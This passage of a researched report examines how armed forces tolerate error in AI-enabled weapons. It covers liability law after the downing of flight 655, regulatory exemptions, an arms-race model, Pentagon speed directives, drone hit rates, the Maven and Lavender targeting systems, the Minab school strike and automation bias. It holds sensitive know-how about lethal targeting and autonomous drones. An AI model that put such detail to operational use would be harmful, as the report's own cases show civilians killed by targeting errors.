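The judges accepted that a court could hear a claim for damages over a military operation. But the law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes combat "during time of war", and the judges held that this covered the undeclared naval conflict with Iran. They gave three main reasons for the exception. Fear of lawsuits makes people careful, and Congress did not want troops to be very cautious in combat. War also has countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate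 only those hurt by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harming enemy civilians while trying to save their own lives. The exception applies whether the crew chose its target carefully or carelessly.

The companies were private and had no immunity of their own, but the Ninth Circuit protected them because it held that neither the government nor its contractors owed a "duty of reasonable care" to people at whom the military directed force. The judges wrote that Aegis might exist partly to protect American sailors, but that it surely did not exist to protect enemy forces or people associated with them. American negligence law therefore gave the passengers of flight 655 a weight of zero in the decision rule.

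If liability makes people careful, as the judges assumed, removing it should make them less careful. Less caution may be desirable in a captain who has a few minutes to decide, but it is much harder to defend in an engineer who has years to decide whether the captain's main screen should show an aircraft's altitude.

In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to relatives of the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 per victim, without accepting legal liability. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing paid $500 million into a fund for the families of the 346 victims, about $1.4 million per victim, in addition to settling their lawsuits. The makers of Aegis paid nothing under the 1996 agreement, which was between two governments.

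Contractors also have a legal defence when their equipment kills American troops. In 1983 a Marine pilot survived a helicopter crash at sea but drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. His father sued the manufacturer. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) explains the test that the Supreme Court adopted in that case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A contractor is not liable for a dangerous design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition helps safety, because a manufacturer that hides a fault loses its protection. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft*, a case about Marines killed by an American missile in the 1991 Gulf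 War, a trial judge extended the defence to manufacturing defects in high-tech equipment that has no use outside combat.

American troops generally can't sue their government for injuries connected with their service, under a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, *Feres v. United States*. Foreign civilians usually can't sue it either, so liability can't explain why the Pentagon resists friendly fire more strongly than harm to foreign civilians. But when friendly fire kills soldiers, their families can write to Congress and their comrades may stop trusting the weapon.

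Contractors lost some of their protection from lawsuits in April 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, a soldier, had been severely injured in 2016 when an employee of a subcontractor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army blamed the main contractor, Fluor, for supervising the bomber badly. Six of the nine justices let Hencely sue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did.

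This ruling could matter for AI because the justices noted that the *Boyle* defence generally doesn't cover a stock product, or a defect that the government's specifications didn't address. The Pentagon buys commercial AI models, and it would struggle to write precise specifications for behaviour that a model learned in training. But Hencely was an American soldier whom the contractor was supposed to help protect, and the justices did not decide whether a weapon's maker owes anything to a foreign bystander.

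Contractors may now charge more or refuse some work. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that they were likely to rethink risk and pricing. Congress could give them back broader immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). It has already done this for contractors that test atomic weapons.

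### Exemptions and secrecy

The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its requirements on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping therefore cover software that ranks job applicants but not military software that ranks targets. Legislators excluded these uses mainly because national security is the responsibility of each member state and because they considered international law a better framework for governing lethal force. But international law sets no maximum error rate for weapons and provides no outside inspector.

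The AI Act doesn't set a numerical error rate for most civilian AI, so its military exemption mainly removes scrutiny by civilian authorities, who can demand documents, order changes and impose fines. If someone later uses a military system for a civilian purpose, the act applies to that use.

The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence, and the White House's 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI exclude national security systems. These exemptions are partly a result of the military's tolerance of failures, because governments wrote them so that they could decide for themselves which failures to accept.

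Secrecy limits outside scrutiny further, sometimes for good reason. Drivers can protect themselves if a carmaker announces that its brakes fail in the cold, but a navy that announces the angle from which its radar misses missiles helps an attacker. Secrecy can also stop a weapon's own users from finding out why it failed. After the 1987 attack on the USS Stark, families of sailors sued companies responsible for Phalanx, the automated gun that was the ship's last defence and had not fired. Appeal courts ended the cases in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991) and *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992) because a trial would have risked exposing state secrets, so no jury considered whether the gun was defective.

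The same privilege could limit the effect of the Fluor ruling. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, noted that the government had not ruled out using the privilege in Hencely's case.

### Racing a rival

Competition can make an armed force accept more risk than it would choose alone. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority in complex technologies such as AI and synthetic biology does not guarantee security. When one country adopts them to stay ahead, others follow, and each new user adds to the chance of an accident that spreads across borders. A careful country can therefore suffer from a rival's careless mistake, perhaps after pushing that rival to hurry. Danzig also doubted that keeping people in the decision process would be enough, because they can't always follow such fast and complicated systems.

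In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre worries that countries will cut corners on testing military AI because each thinks another is about to get ahead. He argues that current military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model of how this could happen even if everyone behaves rationally. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are.

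Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning in this way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

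The leader can maintain a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or be completely safe if *d*/*e* is 1 or higher. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Hostility (*e*) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster) | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The danger is greatest in a close race between bitter enemies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the risk, and that the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. This suggests that openness may not calm a race.

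This model fits most automated weapons badly. An army that fields a poor drone can replace it a few months later, whereas the model assumes a single race with one winner. A bad drone also mainly hurts the army that bought it, which gives that army a reason to test. And making a drone safer doesn't always make it less effective, since a drone that attacks a tractor is wasted. The model is more relevant to mistakes that harm everyone, such as an automated system starting a war that neither side wanted.

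There is little public evidence that any country has skipped a particular weapons test because a rival was ahead. But American officials do use the idea of a race to justify fielding AI faster.

### Delay as a risk

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now also called. He wrote that "speed wins" and told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define imperfect alignment or give evidence for the comparison.

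Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding, along with obstacles in contracting and hiring. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement, including testing, that isn't set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

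Under the strategy, the military is also meant to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. This leaves little time to test a new model before the next one arrives. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the public text contains no requirement to count its errors.

The main problem with Hegseth's comparison is that it gives one answer for very different systems. The strategy covers chatbots for three million staff and AI agents that help manage battles, up to "kill chain execution" (carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it). Delay may well be the greater risk for a chatbot that summarises reports, but mistakes by software that picks targets can kill people, so the risks of delay and error need to be weighed separately for that software.

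Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In peacetime, delivering a weapon six months late leads to no deaths unless a war starts in those six months, so delays for testing do the least harm then. But the United States was at war with Iran by March 2026, and an armed force can't always finish its tests before it has to fight.

In the same strategy, Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". This would remove suppliers' limits on their own products, which are another outside check. According to Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026), Anthropic risked a $200 million contract by refusing to drop its limits, which also covered mass domestic surveillance.

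Hegseth has taken a similar approach to weapons that stop drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September in which he tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. In a corrected version dated 5 November, he tells them to record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026). They must report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's work against drones.

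*Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of the September version. Under that version, lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change has created a new risk. If an official takes more than 30 days to decide, whoever made the request must notify Hegseth's office. Officials may grant temporary or conditional approval only when tests support a judgement that the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not authorise anyone to compromise the safety of troops or the public.

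Recording refusals makes sense because officials have an incentive to refuse or delay even when the decision rule favours approval. An official who approves a jammer that brings down a friendly helicopter will face an inquiry. If the official instead spends a year on the paperwork and a drone kills soldiers in the meantime, nobody may connect the deaths to the delay. Hegseth put the point more strongly in an earlier order on buying drones, where he wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*.

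The new record may push officials too far toward approval. Their refusals go to a task force whose job includes removing barriers to these weapons, so an official with real doubts may find it easier to approve. The Pentagon's safety rules already require a signature from whoever accepts a known hazard, so there should be a record of both approvals and refusals. To compare them, officials would need to estimate the "risk of inaction", including how likely an attack is during the delay and how much harm it would do.

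The task force will also store hazard assessments for the services to share. This saves work when an assessment is right, but an error in one could spread to every service that relies on it.

Federal agencies were more explicit about testing in another agreement that month. *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) reports that five departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment. They also aimed to avoid compromising civilian safety, according to the headline of Vincent (2026), *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. The agreement followed the dispute over the laser at El Paso, and it concerns weapons that may be used near American homes and airports. People living there can vote, go to court and turn to an aviation regulator, so officials have strong reasons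 to take full account of the risk to their lives.

### Do commanders insist on reliability?

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, has long argued that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. He discusses these reasons in *When Speed Kills* (2019), a paper on autonomous weapons and deterrence. Commanders want predictable weapons because a failure can lose a battle or kill their own troops. They may therefore hold back an autonomous weapon even if no regulator tells them to.

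Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider found some support for this in *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), which surveyed American personnel who direct air strikes from the ground. Many preferred crewed aircraft to drones when friendly troops were close to the target. But part of the reason was trust in a pilot who was present and shared the danger, not evidence that drones miss more often.

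The argument is strongest when a failure is visible and hurts the people who chose the weapon. It helps explain the Army's caution with its SWORDS robots and commanders' reluctance to fire the anti-ship Tomahawk at long range.

The argument is weaker when the people who use a weapon are not the ones who buy it. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often exploded early or not at all. The Navy had tested it very little, partly to save money. The crews wanted a reliable torpedo but had no power over the design. Clay Blair writes in *Silent Victory* (1975) that they complained for well over a year while the office responsible for torpedoes blamed them for missing. The Navy did not fix the last major fault until late 1943.

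Commanders can also misjudge how reliable a weapon is. The Army used Patriot's automatic functions in 2003 because it trusted them, and wanting reliable weapons does not help a crew that wrongly believes it already has them. A commander may also care more about some errors than others. To a captain under attack, a reliable air-defence system is one that never lets a missile through, even if that puts passing aircraft in more danger.

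The argument is weakest for foreign civilians, because killing them by mistake need not lose a battle, though it can make a war harder to win. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Luke Condra, Joseph Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that in Afghanistan, an average incident in which international forces harmed civilians, with about two casualties, led to roughly six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. It found no similar effect in Iraq. A commander who cared only about winning would therefore have had a reason to avoid civilian deaths in Afghan villages, where angry residents could join or help the insurgents. The same commander would have much less reason to avoid killing a truck driver far behind enemy lines, whose relatives could do nothing to the army that killed him.

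## How much error is accepted in the drones and targeting software now used in war?

Most small attack drones in Ukraine miss their targets. Israeli intelligence officers say the army relied on software in Gaza that was wrong about roughly one in ten of the people it marked as militants. The army denies this account. A missed drone strike mostly wastes money, but wrongly marking someone as a militant can kill a person who has nothing to do with the war.

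### Why most small attack drones miss

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from its camera. It carries an explosive and destroys itself when it hits. Its radio link is often weakest just before impact because, as the drone descends towards a vehicle, trees and hills come between it and the pilot, and it gets closer to any jammer the vehicle carries. The video then breaks up and the pilot loses control. Other drones fail because of a flat battery, a dud warhead, bad weather, netting over the target or jamming by the pilot's own side. Some crews avoid jamming by steering through a thin optical fibre that the drone unwinds behind it, but the spool adds weight and the fibre can snag.

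Published hit rates for FPV drones vary. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the London research institute RUSI, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025) that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Jakub Jajcay, who flew FPV drones in a Ukrainian unit, reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (June 2025) that about 43 percent of his team's flights hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference. The team's failure rate was therefore about 57 percent or as much as 80 percent, depending on what counted as an attempt.

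### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance lets a drone steer itself at the end of its flight, even if jamming has cut off the pilot. The pilot flies to within sight of the target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone stores what that patch of the picture looks like and searches each new video frame, many times a second, for the best match. If the match drifts to the left, the autopilot turns left.

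Basic software of this kind follows a patch of pixels without needing to recognise a tank. It can lose the patch behind smoke or jump to a similar vehicle nearby. Because a person chose the target, the Pentagon would class the drone as semi-autonomous.

The best-known figures come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which puts the hit rate at 10 to 20 percent without this guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that crews needed one or two drones per target with the guidance and eight or nine without it.

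The size of the improvement is uncertain. CSIS relied heavily on interviews, and nobody appears to have published a trial in which similar crews flew both kinds of drone at similar targets. Ukraine also bought only about 10,000 guided drones in 2024, and by some estimates it used about that many drones of all kinds in an average month. If the best crews got the guided drones first, their skill would explain part of the improvement.

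Ukraine wanted half the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 percent. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. Ukraine has since put terminal guidance on drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute.

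Hit rates can also fall as the enemy adapts. The FP-1, a long-range Ukrainian attack drone, apparently took Russian air defences by surprise in late 2024. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep decline in the drone's effectiveness, which may now be reversing.

### The cost of a hit

If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, an army uses an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, at a cost of *c*/*p*. The table uses $500 for a basic FPV drone, a common estimate, plus an assumed $200 for guidance. The hit rates are the midpoints of the CSIS ranges.

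| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | $700 |
| Hit rate | 15% | 75% |
| Average number of drones per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Average cost per hit | $3,333 | $933 |
| Drones needed for at least a 90% chance of a hit | 15 | 2 |
| Average cost of five hits | $16,667 | $4,667 |

The unguided drone fails 85 percent of the time, but even if a tank survives the first four hits, the army spends only about $17,000 on drones to destroy a vehicle worth millions. The guided drone hits five times as often, so it costs less per hit than the $500 unguided drone at any price below $2,500.

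The 90 percent row applies only if the attempts are independent, but a good jammer on the vehicle could defeat all 15 unguided drones. Repeated attempts also use up the crew's time, and the target may drive away.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, made a similar argument about American weapons in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). He said an AI-guided drone was probably less reliable than a Tomahawk cruise missile but cost a fraction as much. By May 2026 the US Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East.

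### Drones that choose their own targets

Russia has used the V2U, a small attack drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, since February 2025, according to Just Security. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes the parts that Ukrainian investigators recovered. A ground-facing laser sensor may let the drone navigate by comparing the terrain with a stored map. An Nvidia computer module runs the software, which Ukrainian military intelligence says can search for and select targets. Russia sends the drones out in groups of two to about six.

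Sources disagree about how autonomous the V2U is. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* calls full autonomy "likely", partly because Ukrainian analysts found none of the communications equipment an operator would need to control the drone. But Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports a Ukrainian intelligence finding that a pilot can also fly it like an ordinary FPV drone. Both could be true if Russia builds more than one version.

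No one has published how often the V2U picks the wrong target. Calibre Defence expects well-trained software to recognise tanks and howitzers, because little else looks like them. But both armies also move troops in civilian vehicles, and a drone would struggle to recognise those as targets unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in. CSIS reports that Russia has kept using and modifying the drone despite civilian casualties. Allen thinks Russia cares much less than the United States about such casualties and about friendly fire.

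On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone with the same kind of Nvidia module killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. There it selected its own target, most likely the propane tanks, but crashed into a wall before reaching it. Ukrainian officials who examined the code found that its developers had trained it to recognise such tanks.

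The drone's miss explains little of the harm. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have blown up fuel tanks at a civilian gas station, perhaps killing more people. The Russians who chose the gas station bear most of the responsibility. The drone is also a borderline case under the Pentagon's definitions because, as with the anti-ship Tomahawk, people chose roughly where to attack and software picked the object to hit.

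Ukraine has tested full autonomy too. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. Such an instruction removes the need to tell soldiers from civilians only if there are no civilians or friendly troops in the area.

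Ukrainian drone companies said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that they always leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, said this was to protect civilians. He also said automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. This is compatible with a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent for terminal guidance, in which a person has already found the target and the software only has to follow it.

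### Maven's accuracy

Palantir builds the US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. Image-recognition software marks possible vehicles and buildings, and Maven can classify them as targets, recommend weapons and draft plans for strikes. Officers are supposed to review the results and decide what to attack. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), says Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 afterwards.

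The only widely reported comparison with people dates from 2024. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, the software correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, Livingstone reports. The Pentagon has since changed the software a great deal but does not appear to have published newer figures.

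The practical meaning of the 60 percent figure depends on how officers use the software. Suppose there are 100 enemy vehicles, the software finds 60 percent of them, analysts find 84 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both search all the images, together they find about 94 vehicles, ten more than the analysts would alone. If the analysts look only at what the software has flagged, they find about 50. Neither number measures how many harmless objects are mistaken for enemy vehicles, which matters more to civilians.

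Maven's advantage is speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Stanley (2026), a Pentagon official, told Congress that during the war with Iran, the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours.

Targeting software's confidence ratings can also be far too high. In 2021 a general told Defense One that an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but gave its results a confidence rating of 90 percent. An officer who trusted that rating would expect one mistake in every ten results but get seven or eight. The general blamed the training data.

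There is little evidence of Maven's accuracy in combat. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced Maven there in December 2017. The Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year and was carrying out more of them, so the increase does not show that Maven made strikes less accurate. Shabibi also found no sign that it made them safer. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified. The Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

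In one case that Shabibi describes, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike that followed may have been a mistake. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The detection would count as a success in a test of image recognition, regardless of who was in the vehicle.

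### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be in the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data about known members and looked for similar behaviour in others, such as frequently changing phones or sharing a messaging group with a known militant. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

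About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand. They judged that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. The sources said commanders knew about the 10 percent error rate and accepted it. The people marked by mistake included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and men who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone.

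If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's residents, so Lavender would have correctly left more than 99 percent of non-militants off the list. As in the earlier radar example, a very low rate of false positives still meant a large number of mistakes.

The 10 percent figure is also rough. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent. More importantly, the check applied to only one version of the list. The number of names depended on where the army set the cut-off score, and one source said the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative. Lowering the cut-off or broadening the definition could have raised the error rate without anyone repeating the check.

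The sources said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman carrying a militant's old phone. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours.

Even a list with no wrong names would not have protected most civilians. According to the sources, the army often bombed suspected militants at home at night, and in the early weeks it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Ten such strikes could kill up to 200 other people. The 10 percent error rate does not include those deaths, because commanders had accepted them in advance.

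The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published the sample or the list. In a 2023 lecture, an officer in Israel's electronic intelligence unit described using machine learning to find unknown militants from data about known ones, which supports part of the account. The lecture doesn't establish the error rate or how long officers spent on each name.

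### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 157 (a UN mission) to 182 (Iranian state media). The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Livingstone reports that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between them, sometime between 2013 and 2016.

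The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials. In March, one said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In April, investigators gave their findings to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. KEYT, relaying CNN, reported that the failures went back years and that planners had used outdated intelligence.

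An intelligence analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The people who needed the analyst's note never saw it because the systems were not connected. The school also had its own website.

AI's role in the strike is less clear. In March, officials told the New York Times that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. The Nightly carried the report as *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had given Maven old data.

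Later reports gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in the Pentagon's review had listed overreliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, repeats these findings, but its headline goes well beyond them. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

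Congress has not settled the matter. On 16 September the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing it had announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). All five witnesses came from research institutes or advocacy groups, and none from the Pentagon, so they could not reveal who or what had selected the school. They warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

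The main unanswered question is whether Maven identified the site from new data or repeated an old database entry. If it repeated an old entry, planners without AI could have made the same mistake. It is also unclear what checks anyone made before the strike and whether a slower process would have caught the error. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But planners often prepare opening strikes long in advance, so this pace does not show how long they spent on each target. Staff cuts may have mattered as much as software. Politico reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one in February.

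### Errors that go unnoticed

An army usually sees when a drone misses and bears the loss itself, so it has good reasons to improve the drone. A wrong entry on a target list is much harder to notice, because the army records a destroyed target no matter who was inside.

The Minab strike came to light because it killed more than 100 children at a school that journalists could identify. If a strike on a flat kills one man wrongly listed as a militant, his family may know he wasn't one but have no way to prove it to the army that killed him. The published error rate can therefore be far too low. The forces attacking Iran had hit 13,000 targets after a month. If 1 percent of those were mistakes, there were 130 wrongful strikes, and if outsiders could prove only 13 of them, the known error rate would be 0.1 percent.

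Wrong entries on a target list can also affect more strikes than one drone's mistake, because aircraft, missiles and artillery may all use the same list throughout a war. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2025) compared autonomous weapons with software that supports targeting decisions and found that both change the role people play in those decisions.

Commanders' goals can add to the problem. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An officer who measures success by the number of targets will see the benefit of a longer list immediately, but may never learn which targets were wrong.

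### Does human approval catch the mistakes?

American and Israeli officials say that people, not software, decide whom to attack. This protects civilians only if those people notice when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that people often miss such errors, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after advice from a supposed AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests a short introduction to AI could make officers worse at checking it. But the participants were members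 of the public, and trained analysts might do better.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulation, participants briefly saw images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The task was deliberately hard, and people who are unsure have more reason to accept advice, but these participants had no evidence that the robot's advice was good.

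Analysts may be less swayed by the software's mistakes if they assess a site before seeing its recommendation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge the guilt of fictional defendants. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system misled participants more if they saw it before making their own judgement. But assessing each site first would take longer, and most of Holbrook's participants gave way even though they had also made up their own minds first.

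Better software can make the checker's job harder, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered pictures for objects such as tools. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Similarly, an officer who has approved 99 correct targets in a row may well approve a wrong one next. Better software might still reduce the total number of errors, since there would be fewer to miss.

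Most of these experiments gave people enough information to get the right answer. The officers in Abraham's account often had too little, because confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he is a militant. In Minab, an officer who checked the target against the same outdated record would have found no discrepancy. A reviewer needs a separate source of information, such as a recent image or the school's website, and time to look at it. Manson told GZERO Media that the speed of the process is making it harder to cross-check targets.

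Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Central Command has instead tightened its procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI checks could work if the software searches for evidence the planners did not have. A program that read analysts' old notes and compared recent satellite images might have flagged the school.

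Armed forces could measure how well their reviewers catch errors by planting false entries in target lists during exercises and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. No armed force is known to have published such a figure for AI-generated targets.

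## Does tolerance for error decide which AI is fielded first?

Armies accept attack drones that usually miss, and some may accept target lists that are wrong one time in ten. If that tolerance decides which AI they field first, the order in which automated systems entered service should reflect it. Part of the order fits, since weapons that choose their own targets appeared first at sea, where their mistakes endangered few bystanders. But civilians had chatbots and driverless taxis before armed forces had anything similar, which does not fit.

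### What the claim predicts

If tolerance for error decides which AI is fielded first, armed forces should field a capability early when a false positive does little harm, the weapon is cheap enough to lose, few civilians are nearby, or a person checks the output. A capability that meets none of these conditions should be fielded late. "Early" here means soon after the technology works, and no later than civilians start using something similar. The dates below are approximate.

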